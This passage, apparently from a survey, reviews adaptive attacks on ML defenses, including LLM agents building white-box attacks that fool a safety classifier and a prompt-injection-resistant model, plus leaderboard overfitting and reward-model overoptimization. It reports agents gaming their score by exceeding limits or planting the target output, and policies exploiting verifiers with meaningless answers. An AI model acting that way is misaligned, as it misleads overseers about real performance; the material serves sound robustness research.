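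Their main reason was that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. For each one, they read the paper for possible weaknesses, studied the code, formed hypotheses, built a loss function, chose a way to optimize it, and started again if the attempt failed. This shows that one fixed attack isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out a program that chooses among attacks. Such a program would have had many techniques to choose from, since they had needed only existing ones.

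### AutoAttack

The simplest form of automation is a fixed attack that needs no tuning. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Later studies of dummy classes and reinforcement-trained classifiers used it.

Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. They start with large steps and check their progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best image so far. One version uses the standard loss. The other uses a new loss, which for true label $y$ and logits $z$ is

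$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. (AutoAttack itself uses a variant aimed at particular wrong labels.) If the logits for a picture of a panda are 5 for "panda", 3 for "bus" and 1 for "cat", the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5, but would make the gradient of the standard loss vanish, as it did with defensive distillation. On one CIFAR-10 network, the version with the standard loss left 79.7% accuracy, and the version with the new loss left 41.2%.

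The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth uses no gradients and instead makes random changes, keeping those that help. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds, which matters because they fail on different defenses. Against one network, the third attack left accuracy unchanged at 79.3%, while the fourth reduced it to 20.4%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks without random components. A version of the attack that used slightly more computation found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and the reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, the original evaluation had restarted its attack 180 times, and the two results differed by 0.03 percentage points.

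Many defenses could therefore be broken without studying their design. But AutoAttack's designers had already built a lot of human insight into it. Its new loss, for example, corrects for the problem that Carlini and Wagner had diagnosed by hand in 2016 for their adaptive attack on defensive distillation. In a later test, this standard tool reduced the accuracy of defensive distillation on CIFAR-10 to 2.85%.

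The package can't handle a problem its designers didn't anticipate, as the dummy-class defenses showed. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim it was the ultimate attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) went further by using a program to assemble the combination of attacks.

### Searching over known techniques

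Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate the choice of attack for each defense. They took apart the attacks that people had designed for earlier defenses and sorted the pieces into three groups: attack algorithms with their settings, loss functions, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. Their program searches for a good combination:

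1. Use a default attack to find helpful changes to the network, such as removing a layer or replacing a step on the backward pass.
2. Try 64 combinations of algorithm, loss and settings on 100 images, using the results so far to choose the next combination.
3. Keep the best quarter, test them on more images, and repeat until one remains.
4. Set aside the images that this attack fools, and search for another attack on the rest.

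The program makes adversarial examples on the altered network but checks them on the real one. It needs the defense's code, but nobody has to understand the code or read the paper.

Yao and colleagues compared the search with AutoAttack on 24 defended networks. On ten, the search fooled the network on an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images. On the other 14, the results were similar, but the attacks the search found usually ran about twice as fast. The library also included AutoAttack's components, so the search should have done at least as well given enough time. For three defenses, they could also compare the search with attacks designed by hand.

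| Defense | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Under the search | Under the hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues removed the technique people had used against it from the library, to see whether the search could find a substitute. Against the last defense, the search selected a fairly weak attack, which got past the detector because it didn't make the network overconfident.

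The amount of computation also mattered. In another test of k-winners-take-all, with a smaller limit on changes, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 64.91%, and the search at first reduced it to only 63.56%. When each attack could run for up to 30 seconds per image, accuracy fell to 17.70%.

The search gained less than 0.1 percentage points on five leading networks that used improved forms of adversarial training. Either there was little left to find or the library lacked the right technique. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that any such library is incomplete and say that experts are still needed to invent new types of attack. Their program therefore contradicts the 2020 claim only in part, because it can fit an attack to a defense but relies on techniques that people have already invented.

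### Agents that work from a defense's code

A language model that can write and run code might supply the missing parts of an attack itself. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this. An agent receives a defense's code, a correct way to run it, a limit on the change per pixel, and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions that the defended network misclassifies. A defense counts as broken if accuracy falls below half its normal level.

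The benchmark has 51 defense implementations from research code and 24 exercises from a course on attacking defenses. The exercises also implement real defenses, but their code is short and easy to analyze.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built a specialized agent that followed the steps a human attacker would take: run the defense, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps.

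| Model running the agent | Exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

The 13% is approximate, because the paper's counts for that model vary between six and nine of the 51 implementations. But both models did far better on the exercises, so success on tidy code was a poor predictor of success on real code.

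Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 research implementations running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. A one-step attack worked on 13 and the full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

The agent also had trouble when the attack required insight, and never found a fix when it could compute gradients but they didn't lead toward an adversarial example. Giving it the paper about the defense didn't help and sometimes made it do worse. Even a published paper describing how to break the defense made no significant difference. The agent couldn't benefit from knowledge that it was unable to turn into working code.

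These models were current in early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what 2026 models could do on the same tasks. The agents also had a harder job than Yao and colleagues' program, which was given networks it could already run and pieces of working attacks. The agents had to build both from research code.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) gave newer agents a narrower task and more help. The task was to write better algorithms for white-box attacks on language models, in which a program, rather than the agent itself, searches for a string of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen output. The researchers supplied 33 published methods with code and results, a script for scoring new methods, and a fixed amount of computation per attack. The agent read the earlier results, proposed and coded a new algorithm, tested it, and used the score to decide what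 to try next, repeating this about 100 times.

The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best earlier method made the classifier mislabel 47.5% of those requests. The best algorithms from two independent runs reached 75% and 80%.

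In the second experiment, the agent had to make three ordinary models output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then ran its best algorithm on the largest version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning.

The first of these results is closer to an adaptive attack, because the agent improved its algorithm using feedback from the defended model. In the second, the agent built a stronger general optimizer without ever working with MetaSecAlign, and that optimizer then used MetaSecAlign's gradients to search for each string. The agent did not have to choose a new objective for an unfamiliar defense in either experiment, because the researchers had specified what to minimize.

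To see how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers repeated the random-sequence task but gave them only one basic published method. The agents could still use the internet. A lower loss in this table means a more effective algorithm.

| Agent's model | Best loss with 33 methods | Best loss with one method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

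The best earlier method had a loss of 3.78, or 1.70 after automatic tuning, so both agents beat the tuned method only when they had the full library. Without the full library, Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.5, partly because it found another published method online. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of the method it had.

Most of the successful algorithms combined and tuned known techniques. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck. The researchers suggest that there may have been so few because of how they ran the agents, since each attempt had to be a complete attack, which left little room to explore half-formed ideas.

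People also had to keep the agents on task. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it lowered its score by exceeding the permitted string length and trying many random seeds, but this did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could get a low loss by putting the required output into the starting string. The researchers excluded this shortcut because it did not improve the algorithm.

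### Trained opponents in Go

In the board game Go, the attacker can be a trained policy. Players take turns placing stones and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The strongest programs play far better than any human. They learn mainly by playing against themselves, and they search through possible continuations before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's weights or gradients. Because a random player almost always loses to KataGo, the researchers started with earlier, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

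The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing at the wrong moment, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version. But running the training procedure again on the defended program produced an adversary with a completely different strategy, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

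KataGo was much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. At that setting, the second adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo without the passing rule and 95.7% with the rule. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, so it had not become a strong Go player. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

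KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions where a ring was about to be captured. Eventually, the adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained program, even when the program searched fairly few positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of the same trick.

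Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was the developer's continued training on such positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo against an adversary and the adversary against KataGo. The third was a new program trained with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. The original ring adversary won few or no games against any of the three, but new adversaries did much better.

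| Defense | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same program | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two rows are for different adversaries, and so are the two rows for the nine-round defense. All the adversaries used rings except the one that won 91% of games, which used a new trick. The two adversaries with the highest win rates against retrained versions of KataGo needed only about 5% or 6% as much computation as the programs they beat.

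The defenses did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. The other adversary did better against deep search but required more training. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any particular adversary took little compute compared with training a new adversary. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program robust, but their nine rounds were not enough.

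### Feedback, knowledge and known methods

These attackers differed in how much they relied on feedback, knowledge of the defense and a library of known methods.

| Attacker | Feedback | Knowledge of the defense | Known methods | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Loss on each image | The network and its gradients | Four fixed attacks | The attacks and all their settings |
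| Yao and colleagues' search | Success of each combination | Code | Pieces of earlier attacks | Every piece in the library |
| AutoAdvExBench agent | Results of its programs | Code, sometimes the paper | Whatever the model had learned | The order of the four steps |
| *Claudini* | Loss for each algorithm | The model and its gradients | 33 published methods | The objective, and a ban on shortcuts |
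| First Go adversaries | Results of games | KataGo's response to any position | No earlier attacks | The training method and a series of weaker opponents |

The last two rows seem to give conflicting evidence about the value of a library. With only one method to start from, neither agent in *Claudini* matched the best earlier method after tuning, while the first Go adversaries started with no earlier attacks and found weaknesses that nobody was known to have exploited in the three years since KataGo's release. The amount of feedback may explain this difference. An agent in *Claudini* tried about 100 algorithms, while the ring adversary trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor. A library may let an attacker succeed with far fewer attempts, but an attacker that can make enough attempts may not need one.

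The 2020 claim holds up best for deciding what to optimize. People did this for every attacker in the table, although Yao and colleagues' program could choose from a list of loss functions. Finding the right loss for an unfamiliar image defense may take an expert. In Go, choosing the objective took no insight, because the attacker's goal was to win and the game's result showed whether it had.

A policy trained on an evaluator's scores is closer to the Go adversary in this respect, because training rewards whatever raises the score and nobody has to work out an objective that exposes the evaluator's errors. The reinforcement-learning attacker on language-model defenses had a similar advantage, although it also received a description of each defense. The Go adversaries show that an optimizer can find a serious weakness without such a description, but they had a great many games to learn from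 and a series of opponents they could sometimes beat early in training.

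## Why does feedback make a passed test less informative?

A test measures performance on a limited number of cases to estimate performance on all the others. The usual formulas for the accuracy of these estimates assume that nobody used the test's earlier answers to decide what to test next. If somebody did, the estimate can be far off, even though every answer was correct for the cases in the test.

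### Oblivious and adaptive opponents

An oblivious opponent fixes all its inputs before seeing any answers, while an adaptive opponent can choose each input after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The difference matters for streaming algorithms, which read a long sequence of items once and estimate some statistic without enough memory to store the items. Most of them make random choices at the start. As Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, their guarantees usually cover even the worst possible sequence, provided it was fixed before the algorithm made its random choices. So an oblivious opponent will very probably fail to make the estimate inaccurate, even after reading the code, but an adaptive one can gradually learn about the random choices from the outputs.

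Suppose a program estimates the sum of the squared counts of the items it has seen. For three As and two Bs, the correct answer is 9 + 4 = 13. The simplest version of a well-known method assigns each kind of item a random sign, +1 or −1, adds up the signs as items arrive, and reports the square of the total. For any fixed sequence, the estimate is correct on average over the random signs.

Suppose someone sends A 100 times. The total is 100 or −100, so the report is 10,000, which is correct. They then send B once. If B has the same sign as A, the report rises to 10,201, and otherwise it falls to 9,801. They try 20 items this way, find that ten raised the report, and keep sending those ten. After $r$ more copies of each, for large $r$, the true value is about $10r^2$ but the report is about $100r^2$, ten times too high. The full method averages many such totals and is harder to attack, but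 Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that an adaptive opponent can defeat it too, even one who can only add items.

A program that automatically repeated whatever raised the report would cause the same error as the person in this example, who doesn't need to know that the signs exist or want the report to be wrong. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues give the example of a database user whose next update depends on the database's last response. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) describes a network monitor that limits or re-routes traffic when it flags something suspicious, which changes the traffic it measures next. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds optimization procedures, which use earlier estimates to choose the next step. Training a policy on an evaluator's scores is one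 such procedure.

### Adaptive data analysis

The same problem affects test sets. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) study an analyst who wants to know about a population but can only question someone who holds $n$ random samples from it. The analyst asks for the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1. A classifier's accuracy is one such average, where the quantity is 1 for an example the classifier labels correctly and 0 otherwise. The obvious way to answer is to give the average over the samples.

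If the analyst fixes $k$ questions in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any of the $k$ answers misses the population average by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr[\text{some answer is off by more than } \varepsilon] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 10,000 samples and 400 questions, there is a 95% probability that all the answers are within 2.2 percentage points of the truth. Asking more questions increases the worst error only slightly, because it grows like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$.

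If the questions depend on earlier answers, the formula has to cover every question that the analyst might have asked. Suppose each answer is just yes or no. There are two possible second questions, four possible third questions, and about $2^k$ possible questions by the end. Putting $2^k$ in place of $k$ turns $\log k$ into something proportional to $k$:

$$\text{fixed questions: } \sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive questions: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

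*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) points out that the second rate is no better than splitting the samples into $k$ parts and using a new part for each question.

This argument puts an upper limit on the error but doesn't show that errors that large occur. Dwork and colleagues explain how they can occur when the answers are plain averages. By asking about as many questions as there are data points in the sample, the analyst can work out nearly the whole sample, and then ask a last question for which the sample's average is far from the population's. Only the last question has to depend on earlier answers.

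### A leaderboard with coin-flip labels

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack of this type on machine-learning competitions. Participants submit labels for a set of test examples. The host scores each submission against the hidden correct labels and posts the scores on a public leaderboard.

Suppose the host has 10,000 hidden labels and chose them all by flipping coins, so that nobody can really predict them. A participant who never looks at the examples can do the following:

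1. Submit 400 lists of random guesses and note their scores.
2. Reverse every guess in the lists that scored below half, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%.
3. For each example, take a majority vote of the 400 lists, and submit the result.

(Blum and Hardt's version throws away the low-scoring lists. Reversing them makes use of all 400.)

The scores in the first step vary around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best of the 400 will be about 51.5%, which is within the 2.2-point limit for fixed questions. After the second step, the lists are right about 50.4% of the time on average. That is a tiny advantage, but the participant made the lists independently, so a majority vote adds the advantages together. The expected score is

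$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) = \Phi(0.16) \approx 56.3\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% | 50% |
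| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The second column shows the error that luck can produce without feedback, and the third shows what one use of feedback adds. For fixed lists, Hoeffding's inequality rules out an error of 6.3 points at the same level of confidence unless there are nearly $10^{33}$ lists.

Blum and Hardt ran their attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which the leaderboard used for scoring. The leaderboard score improved steadily with more submissions, but the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. They also proved that rounding the scores gives little protection, because the attack still works if each score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percentage point in the example above. Kaggle, the company whose competitions they studied, rounded to five decimal places.

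### Answers that reveal less

The person holding the samples can make feedback harder to exploit by adding random noise to the averages. If the host in the example added noise with a standard deviation of two points to each published score, the participant would often reverse the wrong lists, and the majority vote would match only about 51.5% of the hidden labels. The noise would also make every published score less accurate.

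Dwork and colleagues showed that such noise works in general. They used differential privacy, a condition originally meant to protect personal data, under which changing any one sample hardly changes the probability of any answer. The answers then carry little information about the particular samples, so the analyst's next question can't be fitted to them very closely. Gribelyuk and colleagues compare how many samples different methods need. For 10,000 questions and an error of at most 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their formulas give:

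| Questions | Method | Samples needed | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Plain averages | $1/\alpha^2$ | 10,000 |
| Adaptive | New samples for every question | $k/\alpha^2$ | 100 million |
| Adaptive | Earlier methods with added noise | $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$ | 1 million |
| Adaptive | Gribelyuk and colleagues' method | $\sqrt{k}/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ | 20,000 |

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted error. The last method is close to the best mathematically possible for data of unlimited variety, though the omitted factors could be large in practice.

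Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can accurately answer about $n^3$ adaptive questions from $n$ samples. In their proof, the analyst knows the population but not which samples the method holds. The analyst identifies one sample with each round of about $n^2$ questions and, after finding nearly all of them, can easily choose a question that the method will answer incorrectly. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reports that later work lowered the limit to about $n^2$ questions.

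*Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (2016) objects that this analyst has an unrealistic advantage, because they know which samples are possible and the person answering doesn't. This is a fair objection to the proofs, and it means the $n^2$ limit is a poor prediction of what ordinary analysts will encounter. The objection doesn't apply to the leaderboard attack, which works for a participant who knows nothing about the labels.

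### Low average error and high regret

A leaderboard score is misleading because it comes from a limited sample, and fresh labels would expose the error. An evaluator can also be wrong about a kind of output that rarely appears in its test cases. Adding more test cases of the usual kind would be slow to reveal this problem, but a policy in training may learn to produce such outputs.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics of learned rewards, describes an output's true value as the evaluator's score plus an error. The error may be small on average over the data used to build and test the evaluator. But training pushes the policy toward high-scoring outputs, including ones that the evaluator overrates. The result therefore depends on the error on the outputs that the policy ends up choosing. The survey compares the change in outputs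 during training to the feedback loops of adaptive data analysis.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | Probability before training | True value | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Poor | 49.99% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Odd | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The evaluator's average error is 0.0001 because it is wrong only about the odd answer. A fixed test of 500 answers from the untrained model would have about a 5% chance of including that answer, but a policy that maximizes the score will always give it. The regret, which is the true value of the best available policy minus that of the chosen policy, is 0.8, the largest possible here.

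In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Liu and colleagues give the policy that best balances score and penalty:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{s(y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $s(y)$ is its score, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, weakening the penalty has these effects:

| Penalty $\tau$ | Share of odd answers | Average score | Average true value |
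|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.15% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 81.5% | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first the policy improves, because raising the score mostly means replacing poor answers with good ones. With a weaker penalty, the score keeps rising while the true value falls sharply. The evaluator is the same in every row, so it would get the same result on a fixed test.

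Low average error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every answer well enough. Suppose each available answer has a probability of at least $p$ in the data, and the average error is $\varepsilon$. The policy prefers its chosen answer to the best one only because of errors on those two answers. Since each of them makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, the two errors can't add up to more than $\varepsilon/p$. Therefore

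$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

If every answer had a probability of at least 1%, an average error of 0.0001 would limit regret to 0.01. If even one answer has a probability of only 0.01%, the limit rises to 1, which rules out nothing. A language model can write far more answers than any dataset contains, so the lowest probability, $p$, is practically zero, and the limit guarantees nothing unless something restricts the policy to familiar outputs.

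Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a related result for rewards learned from human comparisons. They assumed the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and people choose between answers according to a standard probability model. The usual estimate of the weights gets closer to the truth as the number of comparisons grows, but differences between answers that rarely occur in the data have little effect on this measure of closeness. They found cases in which the policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the data contain.

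In the same cases, regret shrinks as the data grow if the policy uses a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the scores of answers that the data cover poorly. This result also requires a coverage condition. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives a similar guarantee when the data cover a good policy well, but it assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. If the data cover no good policy well, pessimism about unfamiliar answers may also keep the policy away from the best answers.

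### Why a real leaderboard held up

The evidence is mixed on whether feedback makes heavily reused test sets useless. Dwork and colleagues say that Kaggle competitions frequently show significant overfitting, meaning that scores on the reused labels are better than scores on labels the host saved for the end. But Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a Kaggle competition on predicting photograph quality. It had 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, with 3,600 examples for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking.

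The 50 best submissions in the final ranking had scored slightly lower on the public examples than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Choosing submissions by their private scores slightly favors that result, and the difference was no larger than Blum and Hardt saw when they split the private examples at random. By comparison, 1,785 random lists and a majority vote would score about 71% on 3,600 coin-flip labels. The competition shows that a test set can stay reliable after many adaptive submissions, though one competition can't show how often that happens.

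Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation based on their protection method, the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin and otherwise repeats the old score. Participants who only check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their best one are in effect using the Ladder already, whatever the host publishes. Most of their submissions fail and don't affect what they do next. If only $r$ of the $k$ answers do, there are roughly $k^r$ possible histories instead of $2^k$, and the error grows like $\sqrt{(r \log k)/n}$. With 10,000 samples, 400 submissions and five improvements, this is about 0.055, compared with 0.2 for the worst case.

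Two other features of competitions probably helped limit overfitting to the hidden labels. Participants trained their models on separate data and used the leaderboard only to choose between versions. The best submissions in the photograph competition also made errors on mostly the same examples, and such similar submissions cover far fewer ways to fit the hidden labels than independent random lists do.

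### Training directly on the score

Several of these conditions change when a policy is trained on an evaluator's scores. Training uses every score, not just the ones that set a record. With GRPO, the algorithm behind the trained attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second*, even small differences between scores affect training. This makes training much more like the majority vote, which combines hundreds of differences too small to matter individually, than like a participant checking for a clear improvement. A run with 1,000 updates and 1,000 outputs per update would also use a million scores, compared with 1,785 submissions in the photograph competition.

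The incentives differ too. Kaggle decides the winners on the private labels, so participants have a reason not to trust small gains on the public ones. A policy receives no reward for doing well on a reference score that its training doesn't use. And the examples in a competition stay the same, while a policy can move toward outputs unlike any in the evaluator's tests. This last difference is probably the most important, because even new test cases of the old kind may miss the evaluator's errors on such outputs.

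The worst-case formulas still can't predict how a training run will go. They describe errors that come from random sampling, while an evaluator's errors may be rare, or scattered so irregularly that learning to exploit one doesn't help with the next. The policy also has to come across an error before it can learn from it. An answer with a probability of 0.01% will appear about 100 times in a million outputs, which may be enough for training to reinforce it. An answer with a probability of $10^{-12}$ will almost certainly never appear unless training first makes similar answers more common.

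## What happens when a policy is trained against an evaluator that passed its tests?

Some policies trained against evaluators that passed their tests improve steadily, while others come to produce worthless outputs that the evaluator scores highly. The evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In ordinary training, researchers use an evaluator's scores as rewards to improve a model, and the policy may happen to exploit the evaluator's errors. In a deliberate attack, they train a policy to find outputs that the evaluator overrates. Ordinary training better shows what developers are likely to encounter, but an attack can reveal errors that ordinary training might never reach. Both need a separate reference score, because the evaluator's own score rises whether or not the outputs improve.

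### Reward-model overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made early, careful measurements of ordinary training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people.

1. Treat the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the true quality of an answer.
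2. Use the gold model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing.
3. Train smaller reward models, called proxies, on the remaining choices.
4. Optimize a policy against one proxy and record the gold score as well.

They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

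To describe these curves, they measured how far the optimized policy $\pi$ had moved from the original $\pi_0$. Their measure was based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the new policy's answers $y$. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence and the gold score starts at 0, the curves are approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

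The constant $\alpha$ describes the early improvement, and $\beta$ describes the later decline. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at 1 when the proxy selects from about 150 answers, and falls to 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and checked its predictions for up to 60,000.

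They mostly attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Proxies with more parameters or more data held up better. A penalty for moving away from the original model only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, so they left it out of their other runs. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

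The fixed test was of some use in these experiments, because Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on the reserved comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. But all the proxies were the same type of network and had learned from the same gold model.

The gold score is a trustworthy reference in one sense, because the gold model produced the labels used to train the proxies. However, it doesn't measure whether people would have preferred the answers, and the gold model may be wrong about unusual answers. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that the formulas might fail for more capable policies.

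Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which also accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

### Verifiers for mathematical answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, scored verifiers on a fixed dataset and then trained policies on the verifiers' verdicts. Each verifier checks whether a policy's final answer matches the correct one. Rule-based programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of the right ones, such as 45° when the answer key lists $\pi/4$. A language model can recognize many of these matches, so Huang and colleagues applied the rules first and asked a language model only about the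 answers that the rules had rejected.

Their fixed dataset had 8,000 answers to math problems, and GPT-4o had labeled each answer right or wrong. They measured each language model on answers that the rules had not accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts.

Huang and colleagues used a general model with 1.5 billion parameters as one verifier, and fine-tuned a copy of it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using each version in turn. They also tried xVerify, a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning.

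| Model used after the rules | Precision | Recall | Policy's score on AIME 2024 | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.3% | No |
| 1.5B model, no fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 20.4% | No |
| 1.5B model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 17.8% | Yes |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 21.7% | No |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition. The 17.8% in the third row comes from the best version of the policy saved during training, so it doesn't show the collapse that followed. At about step 450, after some 3.7 million scored answers (8,192 per step), the reward from the fine-tuned verifier suddenly rose. GPT-4o's reward for the same policy fell steeply toward the end of training, as did the policy's accuracy on the benchmarks. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text.

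The same thing happened on two other datasets, at about step 400 on one and step 200 on the other, which covered general science. A policy trained on the general science dataset with the fine-tuned verifier scored 35.9% on a science benchmark, compared with 41.4% for one trained with rules alone and 36.4% before any training.

Answers in the fixed dataset came from ordinary language models, which seldom answer a mathematical problem with a lone bracket. Errors on such answers could therefore have little effect on the measured precision, for the same reason that low average error does not guarantee low regret. Fine-tuning also helped less than it appears to. On the main training dataset, the rules and the fine-tuned model together had a precision of 0.983 and a recall of 0.973, compared with 0.986 and 0.968 for the rules and the original model, so the fixed test barely distinguished the two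 complete systems.

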